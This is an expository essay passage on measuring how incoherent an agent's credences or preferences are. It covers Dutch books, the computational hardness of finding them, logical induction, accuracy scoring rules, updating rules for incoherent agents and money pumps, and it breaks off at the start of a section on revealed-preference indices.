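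We also can't tell from the sure loss which of the three numbers is wrong. The engineer may have good reason for the 0.9 but have been careless about the joint event. Raising the credence in "A and B" from 0.005 to 0.009 would then make the three credences coherent. The opponent's profit is the same 0.4 cents whether the engineer made a slip in the third decimal place or badly overrates the backup pump.

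## Is an incoherent agent safe if the losing bets are hard to find?

The sure losses calculated so far are those an opponent can inflict with the best possible bets. Finding these bets can take an enormous amount of computation. How much this difficulty protects an incoherent agent depends on what the opponent can compute and already knows.

### Why the best book is hard to find

The linear program for the best Dutch book has a constraint for every possible world, and 300 logically independent propositions give more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe. Column generation avoids listing them all, but no known method is fast in every case, because even deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and that a fast way of finding solutions would give a fast way of solving every problem whose solutions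 are quick to check.

George Boole posed this problem in 1854, and computer scientists now call it probabilistic satisfiability. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) summarises the proof that it is NP-complete. First, if $k$ credences are coherent, some mixture of at most $k+1$ worlds produces them, so anyone given the worlds and their weights can check it quickly. Second, if an agent has credence 1 in each of several logical formulas, these credences are coherent exactly when all the formulas can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and a fast test for coherence would solve it.

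An incoherent set of credences has no such short list. Even an opponent who guesses the right stakes still has to check that they win in every world, because they would be gambling if they overlooked one.

In an example of Finger's, a doctor is certain that every patient with a disease has at least two of three genes, but also finds each gene in 60 per cent of the patients. The doctor's beliefs about any one pair of genes are consistent, since two groups of 60 per cent can together cover everyone. But the three rates imply an average of 1.8 genes per patient, which is fewer than two. The opponent buys a one-dollar bet on each gene from the doctor at 60 cents. For each pair of genes, the opponent also sells the doctor a one-dollar bet, priced at a dollar, that the patient has at least one of the two. The doctor pays a net 1.20 dollars and gets back at most one dollar, so the doctor loses at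 least 20 cents. If the opponent leaves out any one of the six propositions, the other five credences are coherent and the opponent cannot guarantee a profit.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though. Finger solves these problems by column generation, using a satisfiability solver to find each new world. Such solvers often handle large practical problems quickly. And many faults need no search. If an agent's credences in q and not-q sum to 1.1, anyone who sees both numbers can find the Dutch book.

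### Opponents who combine only a few propositions

Dragonevskiy uses such opponents to train language models, and also defines a series of limited ones. A $k$-limited opponent may bet on at most $k$ propositions at a time, and a rule of inference must connect them. At $k = 2$ it can bet on a statement and its negation, or on two wordings of the same statement. At $k = 3$ it can also bet on "A and B" together with its two parts.

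Dragonevskiy's theorem of September 2026 gives the most that such an opponent can win per dollar of total stakes:

$$\text{Inc}_k(c) = \max_{S} \; \min_{p \in C_S} \; \max_{i \in S} |c_i - p_i|.$$

$S$ ranges over the groups of propositions that the opponent may use, and $C_S$ is the set of coherent credences for that group alone. The most the opponent can win equals how far the worst group's credences are from coherent, ignoring everything outside the group. The proof applies the earlier result about the maximum distance to each group separately, which works because bets on a group depend only on the truth values inside it. Raising $k$ adds groups without removing any, so the maximum winnings can rise but not fall. Once the opponent can use all the propositions together, the maximum winnings equal the full neutral/sum rate.

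Suppose three radio transmitters, A, B and C, each broadcast on one of two channels. An engineer has credence 1 in each of three statements: "A and B differ", "B and C differ" and "A and C differ". Any two of these can be true together. For example, the first two are true if A and C are on channel 1 and B is on channel 2. An opponent who can bet on only two of the statements therefore can't guarantee a profit. But at least two of the transmitters must share a channel, so the three statements can't all be true. An opponent who can bet on all three sells the engineer a bet on each for one dollar, which pays one dollar if the statement is true. The opponent collects three dollars and pays back at most two, so the engineer loses at least one dollar, or 1/3 of the total stakes. The nearest coherent credences are 2/3 in each statement.

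So a $k$-limited opponent's failure to win anything doesn't show that the agent is nearly coherent. With more transmitters, the hidden fault can be larger. By a standard argument about random networks, one can choose many pairs of transmitters so that any hundred of the "differ" statements can be true together, but no assignment of channels makes much more than half of all the statements true. If the engineer is certain of every statement, an opponent limited to a hundred of them wins nothing, while one who bets on them all takes nearly 50 cents per dollar.

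This can't happen if the agent has opinions on a whole algebra of propositions, with credence 1 in the tautology and 0 in the contradiction. Bounds from Kalton and Roberts's theorem then guarantee that an opponent who may bet on any three propositions at a time can win at least 1/168 of the full rate. But the algebra doubles in size with each additional possible outcome, so there may be too many groups of three to check.

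Dragonevskiy notes that for any fixed $k$, the time needed to check every group grows only as a polynomial in the number of propositions. The polynomial can still be large. A thousand propositions contain about 166 million groups of three and eight trillion groups of five.

The result also assumes that the opponent knows which combinations of truth values are possible within each group, which is sometimes hard to work out. For example, the opponent needs only one bet to exploit someone's uncertainty about a remote digit of pi, but has to calculate the digit first.

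### Opponents with limited computing time

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead limits the opponent's computing time. Every day, the agent posts a price for a share in each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share pays one dollar if its sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes the sentences it has proved.

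The opponents are traders whose orders for day $n$ can be produced by a program in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, so they may compute for longer each day. The size of their orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no stable prices. For a sentence that means "my price today is below 50 cents", traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it wasn't, so they would trade at every price. If their orders change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which they do neither.

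Garrabrant and colleagues test whether a trader exploits the market by valuing its holdings each day in every world that the published proofs haven't yet ruled out. The trader does so if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader has only a limited sum at risk before the proof appears, and gains 50 cents every day from then on.

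A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each cost five dollars in total. Once the theorem prover shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least ten dollars in every remaining world.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no allowed trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. They prove that a program can produce one. Their program gives each trader a range of budgets and combines all the budgeted traders into one, giving less weight to those later in the list. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world, so the combined trader's total gain never exceeds one dollar.

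Two of their lemmas together give a limit for each trader separately. Trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars has a weight of $2^{-(k+b)}$, and the weighted losses of all the others come to at most two dollars. Its gain is therefore below

$$3 \times 2^{k+b} \text{ dollars}.$$

This is a finite limit, but for the twentieth trader with a budget of ten dollars it is about 3.2 billion dollars.

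Prices that meet the criterion converge over time to a coherent probability distribution. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, then for large $n$ the day-$n$ prices of the three possible outputs for the $n$th input sum to nearly a dollar, however long the program takes to run. If late digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, the day-$n$ price of "the $n$th digit is 7" approaches ten cents as $n$ grows.

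This answer to Savage differs from that of Seidenfeld and colleagues, under whose neutral rates a price of ten cents on the correct digit is still a large error. The error is just as large for later digits on the day they first come up, but a logical inductor avoids any pattern of errors that an allowed trader could exploit for ever.

The logical induction criterion puts almost no limit on losses at any particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. If every price were set to zero on day 23, an opponent could acquire shares in a tautology for nothing and gain a full dollar per dollar of stakes, the highest possible neutral/sum rate. The same could happen on each of the first billion days. Any one trader's gains over those days would be finite, so they wouldn't count as exploitation.

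No program can calculate how long the bad prices might last. Suppose one could calculate, for any theorem and any threshold below a dollar, a day after which the theorem's price stays above the threshold. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a day on which the price is too low for a theorem. The first search succeeds if the sentence is a theorem. The second succeeds if it isn't, because a logical inductor's price for a sentence that has no proof settles below a dollar. But no program can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem. *Logical Induction* calls its own algorithm impractical, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task needs.

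### Learning to choose well

A logical inductor posts prices but makes no decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from decisions instead. Their agent faces an endless series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Every time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

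- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent must have followed its recommendations in enough rounds that the total of rewards minus promises in those rounds falls without limit.

These conditions protect the agent from opponents. Suppose the agent can always decline to bet and keep a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis recommends declining and promises 0.5, and this promise always holds. The second condition therefore allows the agent's estimate to be below 0.5 only a finite number of times. The first condition then implies that its average reward is at least 0.5 in the long run.

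The guarantee covers only the average. The agent could lose the whole 0.5 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million rounds it would have lost 500 in total, or 0.0005 per round, and the total would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't lose an unlimited amount to an allowed trader whose own risk is limited, so in this respect its criterion is stricter. The newer theory also covers only the reward from the current choice. An agent can satisfy it by taking slightly more now even if that leads to worse options in every later round. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their conditions would make the agent coherent in the way a logical inductor is.

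Under mild conditions, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit must itself run for longer than that limit. It needs only slightly more time, since the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. But the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent whose strategy takes more computation than any hypothesis on the agent's list.

### Opponents who know the answer

An opponent without a faster computer can still exploit an agent by setting a problem whose answer it already knows. Suppose the opponent secretly picks two 300-digit prime numbers, multiplies them and shows the agent only the product. The last digit of the smaller prime must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and an agent who can't factor the product may reasonably give each of these a credence of 0.25. For 25 cents, the opponent buys a bet on the correct digit that pays one dollar, and gains 75 cents for sure. Multiplying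 the primes takes a fraction of a second, but no known method can feasibly recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. The logical induction criterion doesn't cover this opponent, because no allowed program can generate the secret choices.

I would not call an incoherent agent safe just because its losing bets are hard to find. The difficulty protects it from opponents who have to search for the bets from scratch with no more computing power than the agent planned for, but gives it little protection from someone who can choose the questions it is asked.

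The difficulty of finding losing bets also does not prevent losses that involve no opponent. Suppose an engineer can fit a filter between any two transmitters for 100 dollars, and two transmitters on the same channel cause 1,000 dollars of damage without one. The engineer is certain that the transmitters in each of the three pairs are on different channels, so buys no filters. Since at least one pair must share a channel, the engineer saves 300 dollars but suffers at least 1,000 dollars of damage, even if nobody notices that the three credences are incoherent.

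## Is it always better to be less incoherent?

An opponent can force smaller losses on a less incoherent agent, but most people never face such an opponent. They want credences that are accurate and lead to good decisions. An agent that moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences is certain to become more accurate, given suitable measures of accuracy and nearness. Reducing incoherence in some other way can make an agent less accurate, and the more incoherent of two agents can have the better beliefs.

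### Measuring accuracy

A scoring rule gives each credence a penalty that depends on whether the proposition is true. Write $s(x, 1)$ for the penalty on a credence of $x$ in a true proposition and $s(x, 0)$ for the penalty if it is false. The rule is strictly proper if, for every probability $p$, the expected penalty

$$p\,s(x,1) + (1-p)\,s(x,0)$$

is lowest at $x = p$ and nowhere else. An agent who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely then expects a credence of 0.7 to score best. Some natural rules fail this test. If the penalty is simply the distance from the truth, the same agent expects a penalty of 0.42 for a credence of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a credence of 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

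Squaring the distance solves the problem. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, adds up the squares over all the propositions:

$$B(c, w) = \sum_i (c_i - w_i)^2.$$

One set of credences accuracy-dominates another if it has a lower penalty in every possible world. If the penalty is continuous, strictly proper and additive (a sum over the propositions), then every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score, and in 1998 James Joyce used a result of this kind to argue for probabilism without mentioning bets.

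Nothing dominates a coherent set of credences, because an agent with those credences would expect anything that dominated them to score better, which strict propriety rules out. For the Brier score, geometry explains why every incoherent set is dominated by a coherent one. The score is the squared straight-line distance from the credences to the actual world, and the coherent sets form the convex hull of the possible worlds. Moving from a point outside the hull to the nearest point in it shortens the distance to every world.

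Some philosophers doubt that a low penalty is what makes beliefs good. Pruss argues that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not much, and develops John Norton's objection that requiring strict propriety unfairly favors probabilism. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, find counterexamples to the standard scoring rules throughout the history of science and conclude that accuracy can't be the only epistemic value. The theorems about penalties are still true, but someone who accepts these objections has less reason to care about the penalties.

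### A path that improves both

Each strictly proper rule $S$ generates a divergence. For coherent credences $p$, it is

$$d_S(c, p) = E_p\bigl[S(c, w) - S(p, w)\bigr],$$

where $E_p$ is the average over worlds under a probability distribution that fits $p$. It measures how much worse an agent with credences $p$ expects $c$ to score than $p$ itself. The Brier score generates the squared Euclidean distance. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence given to the truth, generates the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence. The degree of incoherence $I_S(c)$ is the smallest divergence that any coherent $p$ gives.

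De Bona and Staffel proposed these degrees in 2017 and proved that one way of lowering them always improves accuracy. Let $c^*$ be a nearest coherent set of credences, and move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards it, to

$$c_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\,c^*.$$

If the penalty is also convex, then $c_\lambda$ is less incoherent than $c$ and more accurate in every world. Convexity means that the penalty at a point between two sets of credences is never above the corresponding average of their penalties. Since $c^*$ has a lower penalty than $c$ in every world, so does every point on the way to it. The same property gives

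$$I_S(c_\lambda) \;\le\; d_S(c_\lambda, c^*) \;\le\; (1-\lambda)\,d_S(c, c^*) \;=\; (1-\lambda)\,I_S(c),$$

so an agent that goes a third of the way removes at least a third of its incoherence.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. The nearest coherent credences under the Brier score are 0.5 and 0.5. The penalties below are the same whichever way the coin lands.

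| Credences in heads and tails | Brier score | Degree of incoherence (Brier) | Neutral/sum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The sure loss in the last column also falls at every step. In 2018 De Bona and Staffel showed that a single path toward coherence can both improve accuracy and reduce the sure loss. This had been an open question because people had studied accuracy and Dutch books separately.

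For unconditional credences and the neutral rates, this holds because the coherent set is convex. Let $p$ be the coherent point nearest to $c$ by the distance that matches the rate. When the agent moves to $c_\lambda$, the point $(1-\lambda)p + \lambda c^*$ is coherent, and its distance from $c_\lambda$ is $1-\lambda$ times the distance from $p$ to $c$. This works for any coherent destination, but to be sure of becoming more accurate as well, the agent has to choose the destination by the scoring rule. The argument doesn't carry over to conditional credences, whose coherent set isn't convex.

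Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) builds a theory of imperfect rationality on these results. As Konek describes her strategy, she looks for something valuable that full coherence secures, and then for a measure of distance on which getting closer to coherence brings more of it. If only perfect coherence brought any benefit, people who can never reach it would have no reason to become less incoherent. Staffel explains why less incoherent credences are better, much as Zynda's machinist could explain why a rounder part is better.

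### Agents who are not on the path

Each agent can improve by following the path, but we can rarely use it to compare two agents. Suppose Maria has credence 0.9 in q and 0.5 in not-q, while Tom has credence 0.2 in q and 0.7 in not-q.

| | Degree of incoherence (Brier) | Brier score if q is true | Brier score if q is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.08 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| Tom | 0.005 | 1.13 | 0.13 |

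Tom is much less incoherent than Maria, but if q is true, his penalty is more than four times hers. For every inaccuracy measure of this kind, there are pairs of agents in which the less incoherent one is less accurate in some world.

The degrees do have a meaning for such pairs, though a weaker one. If q is true, Maria could have scored 0.18 by having credences 0.7 and 0.3, and if q is false, those credences would have scored 0.98. Either way she would have gained 0.08, which is her degree of incoherence. In general,

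$$I_S(c) = \max_f \; \min_w \; \bigl[S(c,w) - S(f,w)\bigr],$$

where $f$ ranges over all possible credences. The degree of incoherence is the largest improvement in accuracy that the agent could have had for certain and has passed up.

No $f$ can guarantee more, because the guaranteed improvement can't exceed the average improvement under any coherent $p$. By strict propriety, that average is largest when $f$ is $p$, where it equals $d_S(c,p)$. The guaranteed improvement is therefore at most $d_S(c,p)$ for every coherent $p$, including the nearest, $c^*$. Moving to $c^*$ achieves this limit. For the Brier score, the angle at $c^*$ between $c$ and any world is at least 90 degrees. So, by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from $c$ to the world exceeds the squared distance from $c^*$ to it by at least the squared distance between $c$ and $c^*$. Other strictly proper rules of this kind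 satisfy a similar inequality.

So if one agent is more accurate than another in every world, the first is also less incoherent, because any credences that improve on the first agent's improve on the second's by more. The case of Maria and Tom shows that a less incoherent agent isn't always more accurate in every world.

$I_S(c)$ is also the most, in dollars, that a trader can be certain of gaining in some prediction markets. These markets trade through an automated market maker, which posts credences and lets a trader replace them. When the outcome $w$ is known, a trader who moved the credences from $c$ to $f$ receives $S(c,w) - S(f,w)$ dollars, or pays if this is negative. With the Brier score and posted credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, a trader can move both to 0.5 and gain 18 cents whichever way the coin lands. No separate limit on stakes is necessary, because the scoring rule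 limits what a trader can take. Slight incoherence costs the market maker very little. At 0.35 and 0.35, the distance to coherence and the neutral/sum rate are both half as large, but the trader's profit falls to a quarter, 4.5 cents.

We need a further principle, Graded Accuracy Dominance, to conclude that Tom is better than Maria in some respect. It says that an agent who passes up less guaranteed accuracy is in some sense epistemically better than one who passes up more. Because the degree of incoherence equals the guaranteed accuracy passed up, every comparison of degrees matters if and only if this principle is true. There is no conclusive argument for it, but ordinary choices give it some support. Suppose someone has to pick one of four options without knowing which of two states is actual.

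| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| A-plus | 190 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 200 |
| B-plus | 1 | 201 |

Anyone who picks A wastes 90 for certain, and anyone who picks B wastes only 1, so A is the worse mistake when judged by waste alone. But in state 1, A pays 100 and B pays nothing, so someone with good evidence for state 1 does far better with A. The principle is plausible as a way of grading waste, but it doesn't measure how well an agent has used the evidence, since an agent with absurd but coherent credences wastes nothing.

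The amount of waste also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.5 and 0.62 in a proposition and its negation have a degree of incoherence of 0.0072, and credences of 0.98 and 0.12 have a degree of 0.005. Under the logarithmic rule, the figures are about 0.015 and 0.045, so the order reverses. Graded Accuracy Dominance therefore compares agents only after we choose a measure of accuracy.

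### An agent who knows the chances

Konek accepts Staffel's strategy but objects to using sure loss to measure how useful an agent's credences are. He again uses the example of Joshua, who has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails although he knows the chance of heads is 0.2. Given the true chances, Joshua should choose option G, which pays more than option F on tails but less on heads.

If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he takes G as long as that credence is below 1/3. If he decides by his credence in tails, he takes G only when it is above 2/3. Konek says that, by the true chances, the path to 0.5 and 0.5 is "all risk and no reward". It raises his credence in heads past 1/3, so he wrongly turns down G if he decides by that credence, but it never raises his credence in tails to 2/3. His decisions get worse while his sure loss falls to zero.

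Joshua would do better to keep his credence in heads unchanged and raise his credence in tails towards 0.8. The table compares the two paths at their midpoints, using expected penalties calculated from the true chances.

| Destination | Credences halfway there | Neutral/sum rate | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.545 | 1.48 |
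| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 1.19 |

The midpoints are equally vulnerable to a Dutch book, but one is clearly a better guide to the coin. Even a coherent agent can be a worse guide than an incoherent one. An agent with credences of 0.2 and 0.794 is incoherent and can be made to take a small sure loss. Yet judged by the true chances, it does at least as well as a coherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depend on the coin.

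Staffel can reply that she recommends the direct path to someone with no reason to think that one credence needs more correction than another, and Joshua has such a reason. She also says that her theory evaluates credences and isn't meant to tell people how to revise them. This answers the complaint about the path but not the point about measurement.

Konek's repair is to measure usefulness by what a credence costs the agent in decisions. Suppose someone offers the agent a one-dollar bet on a proposition at a price of $t$ dollars, and the agent's credence is $x$. If the proposition is true, the agent goes wrong by refusing whenever $t$ is above $x$, and misses a gain of $1 - t$. If it is false, the agent goes wrong by buying whenever $t$ is below $x$, and loses $t$. When every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average cost is

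$$\int_x^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2} \quad \text{if true}, \qquad \int_0^x t\,dt = \frac{x^2}{2} \quad \text{if false},$$

which is half the Brier penalty. Making some prices more likely than others gives other scoring rules, and the result is strictly proper as long as every range of prices has some weight. Mark Schervish established the connection in 1989. For every incoherent agent there are therefore coherent credences that guide decisions better on average in every world, and we can run Staffel's argument again with a scoring rule in place of the sure loss.

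The difficulty is that accuracy and usefulness may call for different scoring rules. Let $m$ and $n$ be the weights that two rules give to each price, and let the agent have credences $x$ and $y$ in a proposition and its negation, with $x + y > 1$. Konek proves that some small step towards coherence is certain to improve both scores exactly when

$$\frac{xy}{(1-x)(1-y)} \;>\; r \;\text{ and }\; \frac{1}{r}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{m(x)/n(x)}{m(y)/n(y)}.$$

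If the same rule measures both, $r$ is 1 and the condition always holds. It can fail when the logarithmic rule is paired with the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper. At credences of 0.9 and 0.2, the left side is 2.25 but $r$ is about 2.35, so any step that is sure to improve one score might worsen the other. At these credences, the condition holds when the Brier score is paired with either rule.

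Konek calls the requirement that an agent's two rules satisfy this condition the Similarity Postulate, and admits that he has no proper defence of it. The right weights for usefulness depend on which decisions the agent is likely to face, so the condition could stop holding when those decisions change. The proof also covers only a single proposition and its negation, and choices between two options. But Konek's version does apply to agents who measure accuracy by the spherical rule, which isn't convex and so falls outside Staffel's original argument.

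### Luck and learning

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, finds the betting argument for approximating coherence compelling but doubts that the accuracy argument supports a ranking of agents. He worries that the ranking can depend on luck. If one agent is less incoherent than another, and both respond diligently to the same evidence, what that evidence happens to be shouldn't reverse their ranking.

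In his example, agents A and B each have a curve showing how they spread their credence over the possible values of $\theta$, the unknown chance that a coin lands tails. The area under a coherent curve is 1. A's curve is $1/(1-\theta)$ and B's is $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$. They toss the coin once, and each agent multiplies their own curve by the probability of the result, which is $\theta$ for tails and $1-\theta$ for heads.

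| | Area under A's curve | Area under B's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | π |
| After tails | infinite | π/2 |
| After heads | 1 | π/2 |

B starts out less incoherent than A and stays so if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and B doesn't, even though both agents do the same thing in either case.

Babic leaves out the last step of Bayes' rule, which rescales the new curve so that its area is 1. Much of the result depends on this omission. An agent who starts with a flat curve of height 1 is coherent, but without rescaling, the curve's area is one half after either heads or tails, so the agent becomes incoherent. There is little reason to expect a procedure that makes coherent agents incoherent to preserve a ranking by incoherence. If A and B both rescaled, they would tie after heads. After tails, B would be coherent, while A's curve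 would still have an infinite area, which rescaling cannot fix.

Babic anticipates the objection and replies that rescaling erases the incoherence the ranking is supposed to grade, so the only question left after updating is whether an agent's curve can be rescaled at all. We also can't dismiss agents like A as oddities, since statisticians regularly start from curves with infinite area. He concludes that either the ranking is a poor guide to rationality, or incoherent agents should update in some way other than Bayes' rule.

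In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) work out an alternative that uses the degree of incoherence to judge plans for updating. Suppose Jane and Clara each have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. Both are incoherent, because the first two credences should sum to their credence in B, which is 0.9, but they sum to 0.8. Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A if B turns out to be true, while Clara plans to have 0.3. Jane's plan seems to fit better, since both women consider A and not-A equally likely given B.

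Calculating how much each woman can be made to lose confirms this. Someone who plans to have credence 0.3 in A on learning B will trade bets on A at that price if B is true, so an opponent can treat 0.3 as her price for a bet on A that is called off if B is false. With stakes of up to a dollar on each bet, both women face a sure loss of ten cents even before their plans are considered. Jane's plan leaves this loss unchanged, but Clara's raises it to 23 cents.

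De Bona and Staffel say that a plan satisfies tolerant conditionalization if it doesn't increase the sure loss. The agent can always find such a plan by taking coherent credences nearest to its own by absolute distance and applying Bayes' rule to those. Here, any planned credence in A from 4/9 to 5/9 meets this condition. For a coherent agent, tolerant conditionalization is ordinary Bayesian updating.

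For an incoherent agent, dividing one credence by another can be a mistake. If Clara's credence in not-B were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the only nearest coherent credences would assign 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B but not A", and 0.8 to B, so the right planned credence in A would be 0.5. Dividing her 0.4 in "A and B" by her 0.9 in B would give 4/9, which would raise the sure loss from 10 to about 14.4 cents. The pseudo-Bayes price was safe when the agent had credences only in rival candidates, but this kind of division can be unsafe when the agent also has a separate credence in the condition.

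The proposal avoids Babic's reversals because it grades a plan before the evidence arrives, so the result of a toss can't affect the grade. Also, an agent who follows a plan that satisfies the rule ends up coherent whatever happens. The proposal doesn't help Babic's agent A, because it deals with a finite list of credences between 0 and 1. De Bona and Staffel claim only that some plans are closer to the standard than others, not that incoherent people will become coherent when they learn something. They also don't treat the rule as binding. Someone who discovers which credence is at fault should correct that one, as Joshua should, even if this increases the sure loss from the plan.

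A plan that is good for avoiding sure loss may not be good for accuracy, because the nearest coherent credences can differ between the two goals. This conflict disappears when the credences cover a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If Jane's only credences were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 in "A and B", "B but not A" and not-B, the nearest coherent credences under the Brier score would be about 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133. Applying Bayes' rule to these also gives 0.5, so the same plan is good for both avoiding sure loss and accuracy.

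### The cost of becoming coherent

All these results compare credences without considering the thinking that produced them. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that people with limited time often have to choose between ways of thinking that favour accuracy and ways that favour coherence.

One example is "take the best", a rule of thumb for judging which of two cities is larger. It compares the cities on a series of cues, such as whether each has an airport, starting with the most reliable cue and stopping at the first that favours either city. Its judgments are consistent, but one cue can outweigh all the others. A natural improvement is to keep going until one city leads by two cues. Suppose three cities have the following scores.

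| Cue, from most to least reliable | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The original rule ranks C above B and B above A. The improved rule ranks A above B and B above C, but it also ranks C above A, so its three judgments can't all be true.

The argument that the new rule is more accurate is indirect. As the required lead grows, the rule approaches a simple count of cues, which in many settings predicts about as well as linear regression. This makes a trade-off plausible but doesn't show how often it occurs or how large it is.

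Switching between methods can have the same effect. A man shopping for his aunt thinks hard about which of two cereals she would prefer, then buys that one from memory for months while its boxes shrink and its price rises. When he thinks about it again, he decides she would prefer the other, which contradicts what he believed a week earlier, although neither cereal has changed since then. A shopper who applied one crude rule every week would never contradict himself, but he might keep buying the wrong cereal.

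All of this is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem. The man with inconsistent judgments would still be better off with some coherent alternative, if he could find it without effort. But finding the nearest coherent credences is at least as hard as deciding whether one's credences are coherent, which is NP-complete. Removing small inconsistencies takes effort away from gathering evidence, which will often do more for accuracy.

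It isn't clear that coherence is worth having for a group. David Christensen gives the example of a husband who thinks rain is 25 per cent likely and a wife who thinks it is 50 per cent likely. A bookmaker bets with each spouse at prices that spouse considers fair, and wins a dollar from the couple whether or not it rains. Christensen sees no reason for them to agree about rain merely because someone could exploit the difference. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, reply that the members of a group do have a reason to agree when they share a goal and can coordinate their actions. If such a group can't share enough information to be fully coherent, they say, it should be as coherent as it can. They also acknowledge that a group may learn more if its members disagree, and they have no settled way to weigh that benefit against coherence.

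## Can inconsistent preferences be graded in the same way?

An agent with perfectly coherent credences can still have inconsistent preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) explains how a trader can exploit this cycle. The agent starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. It ends up with A again but has less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

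If the agent pays one cent for each of the three swaps, it loses three cents a cycle. The loss per cycle is the sum of what it would pay for each swap, so an agent with weak cyclic preferences loses little each time. As with repeated bets, the total loss has no limit if the trading continues.

The loss from a cycle of trades can be far larger than the change in preferences needed to remove the cycle, unlike the loss from a Dutch book. Suppose the agent would pay one cent to swap A for C, one cent to swap C for B, and five dollars to swap B for A. It loses 5.02 dollars each cycle, but it can break the cycle by reversing its preference for C over A, which it would pay only a cent to satisfy.

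That reversal repairs the order of the agent's preferences but not the amounts. If the agent now values A one cent above C, the trader can pay it a cent to swap A for C, then charge it a cent for B and five dollars for A, and come out five dollars ahead. To be safe from this trade too, the agent has to change the three amounts until they sum to zero around the cycle, as differences between fixed values always do. The changes must total 5.02 dollars, which equals the original loss. So whether the loss matches the size of the repair depends on whether consistency covers only the order of preferences or also the amounts.

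### Preferences read from purchases

Economists can rarely find out what someone would pay for every swap, so they look at purchases. A shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost no more reveals a preference for the basket they bought. If the other basket would have cost less, the preference is strict. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids any chain of these preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and includes at least one strict preference.

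Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function explains them all. A utility function gives each basket a score, with larger baskets scoring higher, and it explains a purchase if no affordable basket scored higher than the one bought. Afriat's theorem is the counterpart for purchases of de Finetti's theorem for credences, and it too gives only a yes-or-no answer.

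Suppose a shopper buys only apples and rice. In week 1 apples cost two dollars a kilo and rice one dollar, and in week 2 the prices are reversed.

| | Basket 1: 8 kg apples, 4 kg rice | Basket 2: 6 kg apples, 7 kg rice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in week 1 | 20 dollars (bought) | 19 dollars |
| Cost in week 2 | 16 dollars | 20 dollars (bought) |

Each week the shopper could have bought the other basket for less, so the purchases violate the axiom. A trader with basket 1 in stock can sell it to the shopper in week 1 for 20 dollars and buy basket 2 for 19. In week 2 the trader sells basket 2 to the shopper for 20 dollars and buys basket 1 back for 16. The trader ends up with the same stock and 5 dollars more.

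### Four indices

Afriat's efficiency index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, is the usual way to grade a violation. It takes three steps:

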